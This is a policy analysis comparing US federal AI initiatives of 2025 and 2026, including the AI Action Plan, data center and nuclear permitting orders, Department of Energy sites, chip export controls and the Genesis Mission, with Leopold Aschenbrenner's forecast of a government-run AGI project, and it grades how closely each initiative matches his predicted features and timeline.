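# US federal AI initiatives of 2025 compared with Leopold Aschenbrenner's predicted government AGI project

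## What Aschenbrenner predicted and how it can be checked

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person across nearly all fields. He called the effort The Project and expected it to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 the federal government started several AI initiatives. The White House published an AI Action Plan and eased permits for data centers and power plants. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up science with AI, with an order that compares it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Whether any of this is the beginning of The Project depends on what Aschenbrenner predicted, which he worded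 loosely.

Before publishing his essay series *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. In the essays, he extrapolated the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, and concluded that AGI would arrive around 2027 and that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields, would follow soon after. He now runs an investment fund, also named Situational Awareness, which makes money when AI companies and their suppliers grow.

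### The chapter as a forecast

Aschenbrenner makes his prediction about government in one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, part IV, *The Project*. He says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He calls himself a believer in the private sector who would almost never want heavy government involvement in technology, and who changed his mind about AGI after joining an AI lab. But he also spends much of the chapter arguing that the government ought to take over, on grounds of espionage, safety and military command. He predicts that officials will act because he thinks they will come to see the same reasons.

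Some readers see the chapter as partly advocacy. Fortune (2025) likened the whole essay to George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the diplomat's 1946 warning to Washington about the Soviet Union. On that reading, Aschenbrenner was trying to produce the alarm he was predicting. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) calls the takeover of the labs a "proposal" that depends on rapid capability gains, decisive military stakes and AI that people can still control. His motive makes little difference to the check, which is whether a government project exists by the predicted date.

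The chapter predicts a sequence in which each step causes the next. In 2025 or 2026, AI makes shocking gains in capability, brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. Scientists, executives and officials slowly come to agree that AGI is close. There is also a first terrifying demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself, and perhaps the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. The project is under way by "late 26/27/28". The intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make ten years' progress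 in one, follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

Much of the technical half of that sequence has already happened. Stephen Witt of the New Yorker, quoted in Prajan's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), lists four predictions from the essay that came true by November 2026: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defense budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Reviewers have more doubts about the political half. Dubach found the dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are less predictable, and noted that commercial deals and looser export controls diverge from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The early steps have mostly arrived on schedule, but it is unclear whether they will have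 the political effect he assumed.

### Seven features in two versions

The chapter describes seven features of The Project that an observer can look for. Aschenbrenner describes most of them confidently and in detail, then withdraws much of that detail in a few sentences. The table therefore separates the full version he describes at length from a minimal version, which includes only what his text commits him to.

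| Feature | Full version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A national effort to build AGI and then superintelligence | AGI development becomes, in function, national defense work |
| Command | The government is in charge, with an official chain of command | The national security state is very heavily involved, possibly through contracts |
| Leading labs | They merge, more or less voluntarily | They may remain separate companies |
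| Money | Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and a trillion-dollar cluster goes up | No particular sum |
| Site | A few hundred core researchers move to a secure location | No particular site |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies pools its resources | No particular coalition |
| Date | Under way between late 2026 and the end of 2028 | The same |

Aschenbrenner retreats from the full version of his prediction when he discusses how the government might arrange the Project. He writes that it need not be "literal nationalization", with lab researchers on the military's payroll, though it might be. He expects "a more suave orchestration". The labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the cloud companies, the labs and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. Near the start of the chapter he writes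 that the leading labs "will" merge, but later that they "might". In a footnote he points out that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and that by this standard the arrangement he has in mind is unusually private.

A cluster is a large group of AI chips that run together to train or operate models. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview from the day of the essay's release, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the largest training cluster would draw one gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, then ten gigawatts and hundreds of billions in 2028. It would reach 100 gigawatts and a trillion dollars only in 2030, when it would use more than a fifth of US electricity production. By the end of 2028, then, a public appropriation and a construction site should be visible, but not the finished trillion-dollar cluster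 that the chapter might seem to promise. Private spending doesn't count toward this feature, because he expected companies to spend heavily anyway, with total AI investment of about $1 trillion by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's predicted date, "late 26/27/28," spans more than two years. On the earliest reading, the prediction is already due. It seems fair to use the most generous reading, which gives him until December 31, 2028.

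A defense contract that Google signed in 2026 shows how far apart the two versions are. The contract, with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), allows "all lawful use" of Google's AI and, according to *AI 166 Google Sells Out*, commits the company to modify or remove safety barriers on request. This clearly falls short of the full version, because Google still owns its lab, competes with the other labs and decides what to build next.

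Whether the minimal version has come true can be argued either way. The Pentagon is a customer of Google much as it is a customer of Lockheed Martin, and it won real influence over how the models behave. But when the Pentagon orders a stealth fighter, it specifies the aircraft, pays for the development and controls who else may have one. Google would have built its models without the contract and sells them to the public, so the deal is closer to buying trucks than to commissioning a fighter. The minimal version would have come true, without any nationalization, if a contract had paid a lab to train a model more capable than anything on the market and officials had set the schedule and decided who could use it. The full version would still have failed, because it also requires a merger and a coalition.

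The same reasoning separates The Project from the other things governments do about AI. With regulation, officials set limits and the company chooses what to build within them. With a subsidy, including cheap land and fast permits, officials lower the company's costs, but the company still chooses what to build. In ordinary procurement, officials buy a product that exists or that the company was going to make anyway. Aschenbrenner writes that regulation may suit a world in which AI develops slowly, but that getting through an intelligence explosion will be more like fighting a war. In his example, someone has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when the safety measurements look ambiguous and intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model.

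The best single test of the command feature is probably who makes that decision. The Project exists if an official makes it, regardless of who owns the company, but not if a chief executive makes it, even after consultation. A power to block a model's release falls in between, because officials who hold it can stop a system but cannot order one to be built.

### What a slow start proves

Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late, and he cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In his telling, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible well before most of his colleagues, who mocked his appeals for secrecy. Szilard drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government responded by forming an Advisory Committee on Uranium, but little happened after that. Enrico Fermi, whose experiments were central to the work, waited months for $6,000, about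 $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

His second precedent is Covid, when the response was also weak at first and then suddenly enormous. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

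If Aschenbrenner is right about the pattern, a weak federal response in 2025 does not refute him. An observer in 1940 who extrapolated from Fermi's $6,000 in funding would not have predicted the Manhattan Project. But the same precedent can make any federal program seem to support him, since a small one can be read as an early stage, like the uranium committee, and a large one as the project he predicted.

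The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because in 1940 no private company was going to build a bomb. A large effort required a large public budget. AI companies already raise money on the scale of the defense budget without an appropriation from Congress. The government can therefore get much of what it wants, American labs in the lead and very large clusters on American soil, without spending much or directing the work. Patel came close to this point in 2024 when he said that a 100-gigawatt data center "is like a state project". Aschenbrenner replied by citing a report that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion cluster.

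Aschenbrenner's dated forecast will have failed in both versions if 2028 ends and the labs still decide for themselves what to train and when, with the government as customer and regulator. He also calls the project inevitable and writes that federal officials would of course step in if a lab developed superintelligence. A lab that built superintelligence and remained in charge of it would disprove the inevitability as well as the date, and this could happen before 2028 ends. If AI progress stalled, the date would be wrong but the claim of inevitability would remain untested, because the advances that were supposed to alarm federal officials would not have happened.

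*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, grades the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay and states what evidence would reverse each grade. In mid-2026 it listed three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also specified a government AGI project. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defense purchasing, which requires suppliers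 to fill those orders before others.

The Commission's recommendation has exactly the purpose Aschenbrenner predicted, but it falls far short of the full version in most other respects. It wouldn't merge the labs or move their researchers to a secure site, and the companies would do the work under contract. If Congress had adopted the whole recommendation, the result would have been a good example of the minimal version under the Manhattan Project's name. A program's name is a poor guide to what it does, so the contracts and the chain of command deserve more attention.

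### His position in late 2026

In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence in 2030. He now expects it sooner, and in a letter to his investors dated November 24, 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*). *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, Tencent Technology, 2026) explains that he bases this on AI systems doing a growing share of AI research. In the fund's internal model, 2027 alone brings about three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. He concedes that because chips remain scarce, researchers with AI can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments. He thinks this bottleneck will slow the acceleration but not prevent it. In Witt's New Yorker profile, *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026), he says that 2027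 is the last year in which modern life will still feel "a little normal".

He has a financial stake in these forecasts. His fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, after its bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong in July, but it was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Its largest private holding is Anthropic, one of the labs that The Project would absorb in its full version. According to the letter, the leading labs will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic will be among the most profitable companies in the world. Labs could still make profits on that scale under a government project on the Boeing model, but such profits are harder to reconcile with a merged national lab. He might answer that the merger comes later or that shareholders would do well out of it.

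The new date also leaves little time for the government project he forecast. In 2024 he wrote that the government would badly need a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare officials and build a working merged organization. For a 2028 intelligence explosion, that work would have to start around 2026. If he is right about the technology, the government will either start almost at once or step in at the very end. In 2024 he described a late intervention as far more chaotic, with the secrets already stolen.

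## The AI Action Plan and the data center and energy orders: public help for private construction

In 2025 the Trump administration offered AI companies faster permits, federal land and help with exports. These policies relate most directly to Aschenbrenner's predictions of public money for a giant cluster and a coalition of democracies. So far private investors have supplied nearly all the money for American clusters, and most of the foreign partners have been customers.

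### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House set out the administration's approach in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, worker training and the government's own use of AI. The second covers data centers, the power grid and chip factories, and the third covers exports, chip controls and national security risks. The plan lists "recommended policy actions" under each heading, many of them with a lead agency. The Commerce Department is responsible for much of the work, including exports and, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), testing models. The Pentagon is to arrange access to computing in wartime, and agencies with a lot of land are to find sites for data centers.

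The AI Action Plan has private companies lead throughout, while the government's job is to "create the conditions where private-sector-led innovation can flourish". The plan never uses the terms AGI or superintelligence. Its goal is for the United States to have the world's largest AI "ecosystem", and its historical comparison is the space race.

Four passages come closer to The Project.

| Subject | What the White House recommends | What companies must do |
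|---|---|---|
| High-security data centers | Defense, intelligence and standards officials write technical standards, and agencies make more use of classified computing | Nothing, unless they want the government's business |
| Computing in an emergency | The Pentagon makes agreements with cloud companies for priority access | Whatever they agree to in a contract |
| Espionage | Security agencies and CAISI help the labs guard against hackers and insiders | Nothing |
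| Testing of frontier models | CAISI leads tests for cyber and weapons risks "in partnership" with developers | Nothing |

None of this is law, and the plan has no budget. The three officials who signed it describe its contents as policy recommendations. A president can order federal agencies to carry out a recommendation, but he generally needs a statute to compel a company. One such statute, the Defense Production Act, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. The plan's full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), mentions the Act once, as a possible source of money for manufacturing technology such as drones and robots.

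The emergency passage is probably the most important of the four, because a government with first claim on the largest clusters could, in principle, train its own model on them. But the passage's stated purpose is to have computing ready for "a significant conflict". This resembles the Pentagon's arrangement with the airlines, which pledge aircraft for emergencies by contract and otherwise use them to fly ordinary passengers.

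The AI Action Plan calls for data centers that can resist the most capable foreign governments, a standard as strict as any in Aschenbrenner's essay. However, the standard applies only to data centers where agencies run models on secret data. A lab that trains a model on its own servers remains responsible for protecting it.

### The orders on permits and nuclear power

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed an order on data center permits, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Unlike the plan, the order binds federal agencies. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and the power plants, transmission lines, chip factories and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects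 national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data center the order covers therefore qualifies. The list of power equipment includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar.

Most of the order concerns environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must study the effects of major federal actions before going ahead. Trump told them to find or create "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole types of project from detailed study. He also made these projects eligible for a federal fast track with public timetables and told the Environmental Protection Agency to rewrite rules that slow them down. Agencies are to hold one broad consultation on how common construction work over the next ten years could affect endangered species.

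The order is vaguer about money than about land. It directs the Commerce Department to start an initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces, but it gives no dollar figure. The order is also "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies can spend only what Congress has provided. For land, it directs the Interior and Energy Departments to authorize construction on suitable sites and allows the Pentagon to lease out land on military bases.

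Under one clause of the order, agencies must presume that the government lacks substantial control over a project when federal aid covers less than half of its cost. The clause is meant to spare subsidized projects an environmental review, so it would not decide who commands a cluster in a crisis. But it is consistent with the rest of the order, which gives officials no say in what a data center trains.

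The order also revoked one that President Biden had signed six months earlier. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, the official who led the work on Biden's order says it was meant to get gigawatt-scale training clusters built, because the United States would need them to keep its lead. Biden's order also offered federal land to companies that would pay for their own construction, but it required them to bring clean power to match their demand, secure their labs and assess the national security implications of the models they built there. Trump's order has no comparable security condition, so Biden's was closer to The Project on security. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues in *Special Compute Zones* that the government should trade permits and energy for better security, because a lab that pays for strong defenses on its own risks falling behind its competitors.

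Trump's four nuclear orders of May 23, 2025 take a similar approach to electricity. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. One order, on reactors for national security, instructs the Energy Department to get privately funded reactors built on its land to power AI, and to start designating data centers there as "critical defense facilities". The term comes from electricity law, where it marks facilities whose power supply the government should protect. It doesn't give officials authority over the models inside, which they would have in The Project.

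### What happened to the Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department, for example, invited private developers to build on its own land. It identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and announced in July that it had chosen four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the offer a step to "accelerate the next Manhattan Project", according to Site Selection's *Investor Watch* (2025).

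Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant, is the furthest along of the four. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (July 2026) lists the terms. The government contributes the land, and private investors put in more than $100 billion. Brookfield, an investment company, will develop and operate the 1.8-gigawatt campus, and the power company NextEra will build and own its energy infrastructure, including two gigawatts of gas generation. The department did not say which AI companies would use the computers, and the announced terms reserved none of the capacity for the government. Kentucky regulators still had to approve the power agreement.

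The developers expect to finish in 2031, more than two years after the end of the period in which Aschenbrenner forecast that workers would build the trillion-dollar cluster "in record-speed". The project's power capacity is also less than a fifth of the ten gigawatts that he expected the largest training cluster to draw in 2028.

The other three sites are further behind. At Savannah River, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear arsenal, chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center. Gas would power it at first and nuclear reactors later. The NNSA (2026) cautioned that this was not a final lease. For Idaho, the last public step appears to be the request for proposals that Nuclear News reported in *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

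In 2025 a department official said Oak Ridge was ready for "Manhattan Project 2.0". Companies sent in proposals, but by August 2026 the department was turning them down for the time being to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, Ohio, a site outside the original four. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that one of the rejected tracts includes land where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs.

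### Private money and the missing appropriation

Stargate is a private project, though people could easily mistake it for a government one because Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. It is a four-year, $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI, backed by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. The backers and their lenders are supposed to provide the money, and Trump promised to help with emergency declarations. Dubach calls Stargate "functionally a national-security PPP", or public-private partnership, "under commercial wrapping". That seems too generous to Aschenbrenner's forecast, since the government neither finances the data centers nor decides what OpenAI trains in them.

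Private spending on AI now far exceeds anything Congress has approved for it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of GDP. The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main federal subsidy for chipmaking, provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, spread over several years. Aschenbrenner puts the Manhattan Project's spending at about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. The companies' expected 2026 spending is about five times that share, without an appropriation from Congress.

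Data center developers may need permits more than cash. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a year's delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would, and only very large subsidies make much difference. Faster approval is therefore worth a great deal to developers and costs the Treasury very little. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 likewise relies on the private capital already flowing into data centers to expand military computing, according to Defense.info.

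Public money could still put more computing into a single training run than the companies do. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that a national project could bring forward the growth of computing for AI by about two years. Private spending is large, but it is spread across competing firms, and much of it goes to serving customers rather than training the next model. A government that wanted one enormous training run could pay for it or make the companies pool their existing chips.

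The second option is the best defense of Aschenbrenner's forecast. If officials took command of existing clusters in 2028, they would not need trillions from Congress, and abundant private capital would have made The Project cheaper. He gave two reasons for involving Congress, which were the size of the investment and the need for checks and balances. Only the first depends on who pays.

Still, private financing counts against the forecast on balance. It contradicts the prediction that Congress would appropriate trillions, though the deadline has not passed. It also removes one of the usual ways a government gains control of a project. In the Manhattan Project, the Army paid for the plants and therefore decided what they made. Officials who have not paid for the clusters would have to gain control through contracts or compulsion, and the companies have a great deal of money to defend themselves.

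Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, argues that deregulation is only part of the story because the administration is also carrying out "massive government projects" in pursuit of technological dominance. Chen is right that this is not laissez-faire, since federal officials choose sites, select developers and waive obstacles for one favored industry. But this is industrial policy, and the developers still decide what to do with the computers.

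### Allies, customers and chips

Aschenbrenner wanted an AI coalition similar to the one created by the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' resources to build the atomic bomb and agreed not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. His coalition would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies for their industry.

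The Action Plan also mentions an "enduring global alliance", but it would build this by selling American chips, models and software to any country willing to join. Trump signed an order on these exports the same day as the one on permits. As Akin Gump explains in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, companies propose complete packages of AI technology for export, and the Commerce Department gives priority to the ones it chooses. Those companies can then get federal loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for their foreign sales. A country that buys a package gets computing power but no veto over how Washington uses AI, whereas Churchill got a veto over American use of the atomic bomb.

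Buyers do not have to be democracies, either. In May 2025 Trump announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these could put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region. In November 2025 the administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the two countries. As Dubach recalls, Aschenbrenner had asked in 2024, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?", and meant the answer to be no.

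The nearest thing to Aschenbrenner's coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and Britain among the early members. Its members cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals but have not pooled their computing or researchers to build a model. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment was still proposing that democracies build computing capacity together.

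The US both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration scrapped it in May. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls, but in August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. These decisions suggest that the administration does not see the chips as the key input to a decisive weapon, since it is willing to sell them to the country's main rival.

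Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing any. The Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). This is closer to the security response Aschenbrenner expected, and The Project would need a similar rule. But Washington has restricted China's access to chips since 2022 without taking charge of an American lab.

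## The Genesis Mission: a science program compared to the Manhattan Project

The Genesis Mission is the 2025 initiative that sounds most like The Project. President Trump launched it on November 24 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in which he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the bomb program, runs the mission. But the mission is meant to speed up scientific research, and its funding is a few percent of what the Manhattan Project would cost today.

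### What Trump ordered

The order centers on a computing system called the American Science and Security Platform. The energy secretary is to assemble it from the department's supercomputers, secure cloud services and the government's large stock of scientific data. Researchers would use it to train foundation models (large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks) for particular fields of science. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would then devise experiments, and robotic laboratories would run some of them. A chemist looking for a better battery material, for example, could have a model suggest candidates, an agent simulate them and a robot make the best few.

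| Days after the order | What the energy secretary must do |
|---|---|
| 60 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission |
| 90 | Identify the computers available to it, including those of partner companies |
| 120 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | Review the robotic laboratories that federal researchers could use |
| 270 | Try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one challenge |
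| 365 | Report to the president, and then again every year |

Much of this is an inventory of what the government already has. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, described the order as redirecting existing investments. The order commits no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, and the 270-day demonstration is "subject to available appropriations".

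Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, in charge of the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have a leading role, though Aschenbrenner expected the national security state to be at the center of The Project.

The order sets security rules for the platform but not for the labs' own servers. Outside researchers who want access to it must pass vetting and follow federal rules on classification, cybersecurity and exports. In *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, the think tank BISI criticized the order for lacking public rules on how to vet vendors, who owns inventions and when a model becomes classified. Trump left the terms for companies to the energy secretary, who is to write standard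 agreements covering data and model sharing, ownership of inventions, and trade secrets. Companies join voluntarily, and the order gives officials no power to direct their other work.

### Faster science rather than AGI

The mission's goal is for American researchers and engineers to be twice as productive in ten years' time, and their work to have twice the impact, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil described the target as the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Trump's order describes a race to develop AI but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The mission uses AI mainly as a tool for other research.

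In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges, including delivering fusion energy, predicting water supplies and digitizing old nuclear records. One of the more specific ones is to build nuclear plants in half the time and cut their operating costs by more than half. The Institute for Progress (IFP) explains in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the challenges come from research already under way at the national laboratories, and that the Biden administration had planned a similar AI-for-science program. So the government might well have started something like Genesis even if officials had never heard of AGI.

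Some of the work is military. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges that include designing and testing nuclear weapon parts faster and tracing the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source. Weapons engineers use AI in this work much as they already use supercomputers. This still falls short of Aschenbrenner's minimal version, in which developing AGI itself becomes defense work.

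In October 2026, the Department of Energy awarded $159 million to 12 projects that it said would use "Super Intelligence" for science. In July it had called this kind of work "AI-enabled". According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026), Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device, a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that can survive radiation and extreme cold. The awards fund scientific research and have a different purpose from the Super Intelligence Force, a separate body that Trump announced the same month.

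The administration bases the Manhattan comparison partly on history and partly on mobilization. Trump's order states that the bomb project laid the foundation for the Energy Department and its laboratories. Wright argued at the launch that the country's best minds and industries had mobilized before, for the bomb and for the Apollo moon program. Kratsios called Genesis the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", McKenzie reported. Genesis may be the largest since Apollo by number of agencies involved, but not by funding.

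Critics object that the bomb project had a single aim. IFP, which supports Genesis, wants the department to choose fewer than 26 priorities so that Congress can tell whether it is succeeding. Li (2025), who works at a Chinese state-linked research institute, rejects the comparison altogether in *America's Genesis Mission*. Li argues that the bomb was a specific engineering problem that a secret wartime project could finish, while AI improves continually and its advances spread across borders. On this view, the Manhattan label is mostly a political rallying cry.

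A Chinese institute has reasons to tell Americans that nobody can monopolize AI, but Li's description fits Genesis well because American science has no end point. It is less convincing as an objection to The Project. Aschenbrenner treats the intelligence explosion as something like a finish line because he thinks the first country to reach it could pull far ahead of the rest. Whether he is right matters more to the comparison than how many challenges the Energy Department has chosen.

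### The first year

The department announced its first $320 million in awards in December 2025, most of it for the national laboratories, as Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. It also signed memorandums of understanding with at least 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By July 2026 its consortium had 41 members from industry, philanthropy and nonprofits, in addition to the national laboratories and several nuclear weapons sites. The Department of Energy (2026) valued the partners' commitments at more than $800 million, in computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some cash. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of cloud credits and AI tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which probably cost Google less than that to provide.

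On July 22, 2026, the department announced 278 research projects chosen from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits, and states that selection did not yet commit the department to pay. The largest project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. The other 277 average less than $1 million each.

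The October awards brought the total to 297 projects. The $159 million went to second-phase projects, which have larger teams and average about $13 million each. Altogether the department announced roughly $730 million in awards during the mission's first year, and some of that will take several years to spend.

Scientists have argued about where Genesis's money comes from. In Zhang's (2026) interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil described his vision of an "Internet of Science" and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. One such report, Granted AI's *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, put the amount at nearly 10% of the $8.4 billion budget of the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. Because Granted AI sells help with grant applications, its figure needs stronger evidence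 than it currently has.

IFP gives a more informative account of the funding, which covers the $320 million from December and the roughly $293 million the department offered in its first competition for projects. Most of this came from the department's regular budget. The July 2025 tax and spending law provided $265 million in new money for AI at the department and its nuclear weapons agency. Even if all of that had gone into the awards, existing budgets would still have had to supply almost $350 million.

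So Genesis has drawn on money that would otherwise have supported other work, or the same work under another name. Gil can fairly reply that a fusion researcher with a Genesis grant is still doing fusion research. The fields with the most to lose are those the administration doesn't favor. In its 2027 budget request, it proposed cutting Earth and environmental modeling by 76% and focusing what remained on AI and Genesis, according to the American Institute of Physics. Soon after the launch, Adrian Cho, a reporter for Science, had found physicists worried about this kind of squeeze. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would presumably have asked for much more new money.

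### What the $5 billion covers

On the day of the July announcement, Kratsios also unveiled more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis. The White House did not break down the total or say how many years it covered. Agencies' own statements account for about $2.4 billion of that total.

| Agency | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
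| National Science Foundation | $400 million for 20 laboratories that AI can operate remotely | Four years |
| National Science Foundation | $183 million for data centers, services and datasets | No period given |
| Energy | More than $250 million for research awards | Up to three years for the largest |
| NASA | More than $100 million | "The next few years" |

The figures for Defense, Energy and NASA come from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), and those for the National Science Foundation come from Skinner (2026). Skinner also writes that the 278 projects share up to $5 billion, but that is the total across more than 15 agencies and about twenty times the projects' actual funding.

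Little of the money appears to be new. Kratsios told a House committee that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The largest item in the table, the Pentagon's $1.3 billion, was for a fiscal year whose spending bills Congress had not yet passed. The administration did ask Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis and build supercomputers. IFP wrote before the July awards that the House had signaled it would leave this money out and that the Senate was undecided.

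### How far Genesis is from Manhattan scale

Manhattan Project spending peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, which would be $122 billion a year at today's GDP, according to Berg and Ho. NASA's budget peaked during Apollo at about 0.8%, equivalent to $244 billion today, and roughly half of it went to Apollo. If the government spent the whole $5 billion for Genesis in a single year, that would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak, adjusted for GDP. The actual share is smaller because some of the commitments last four years.

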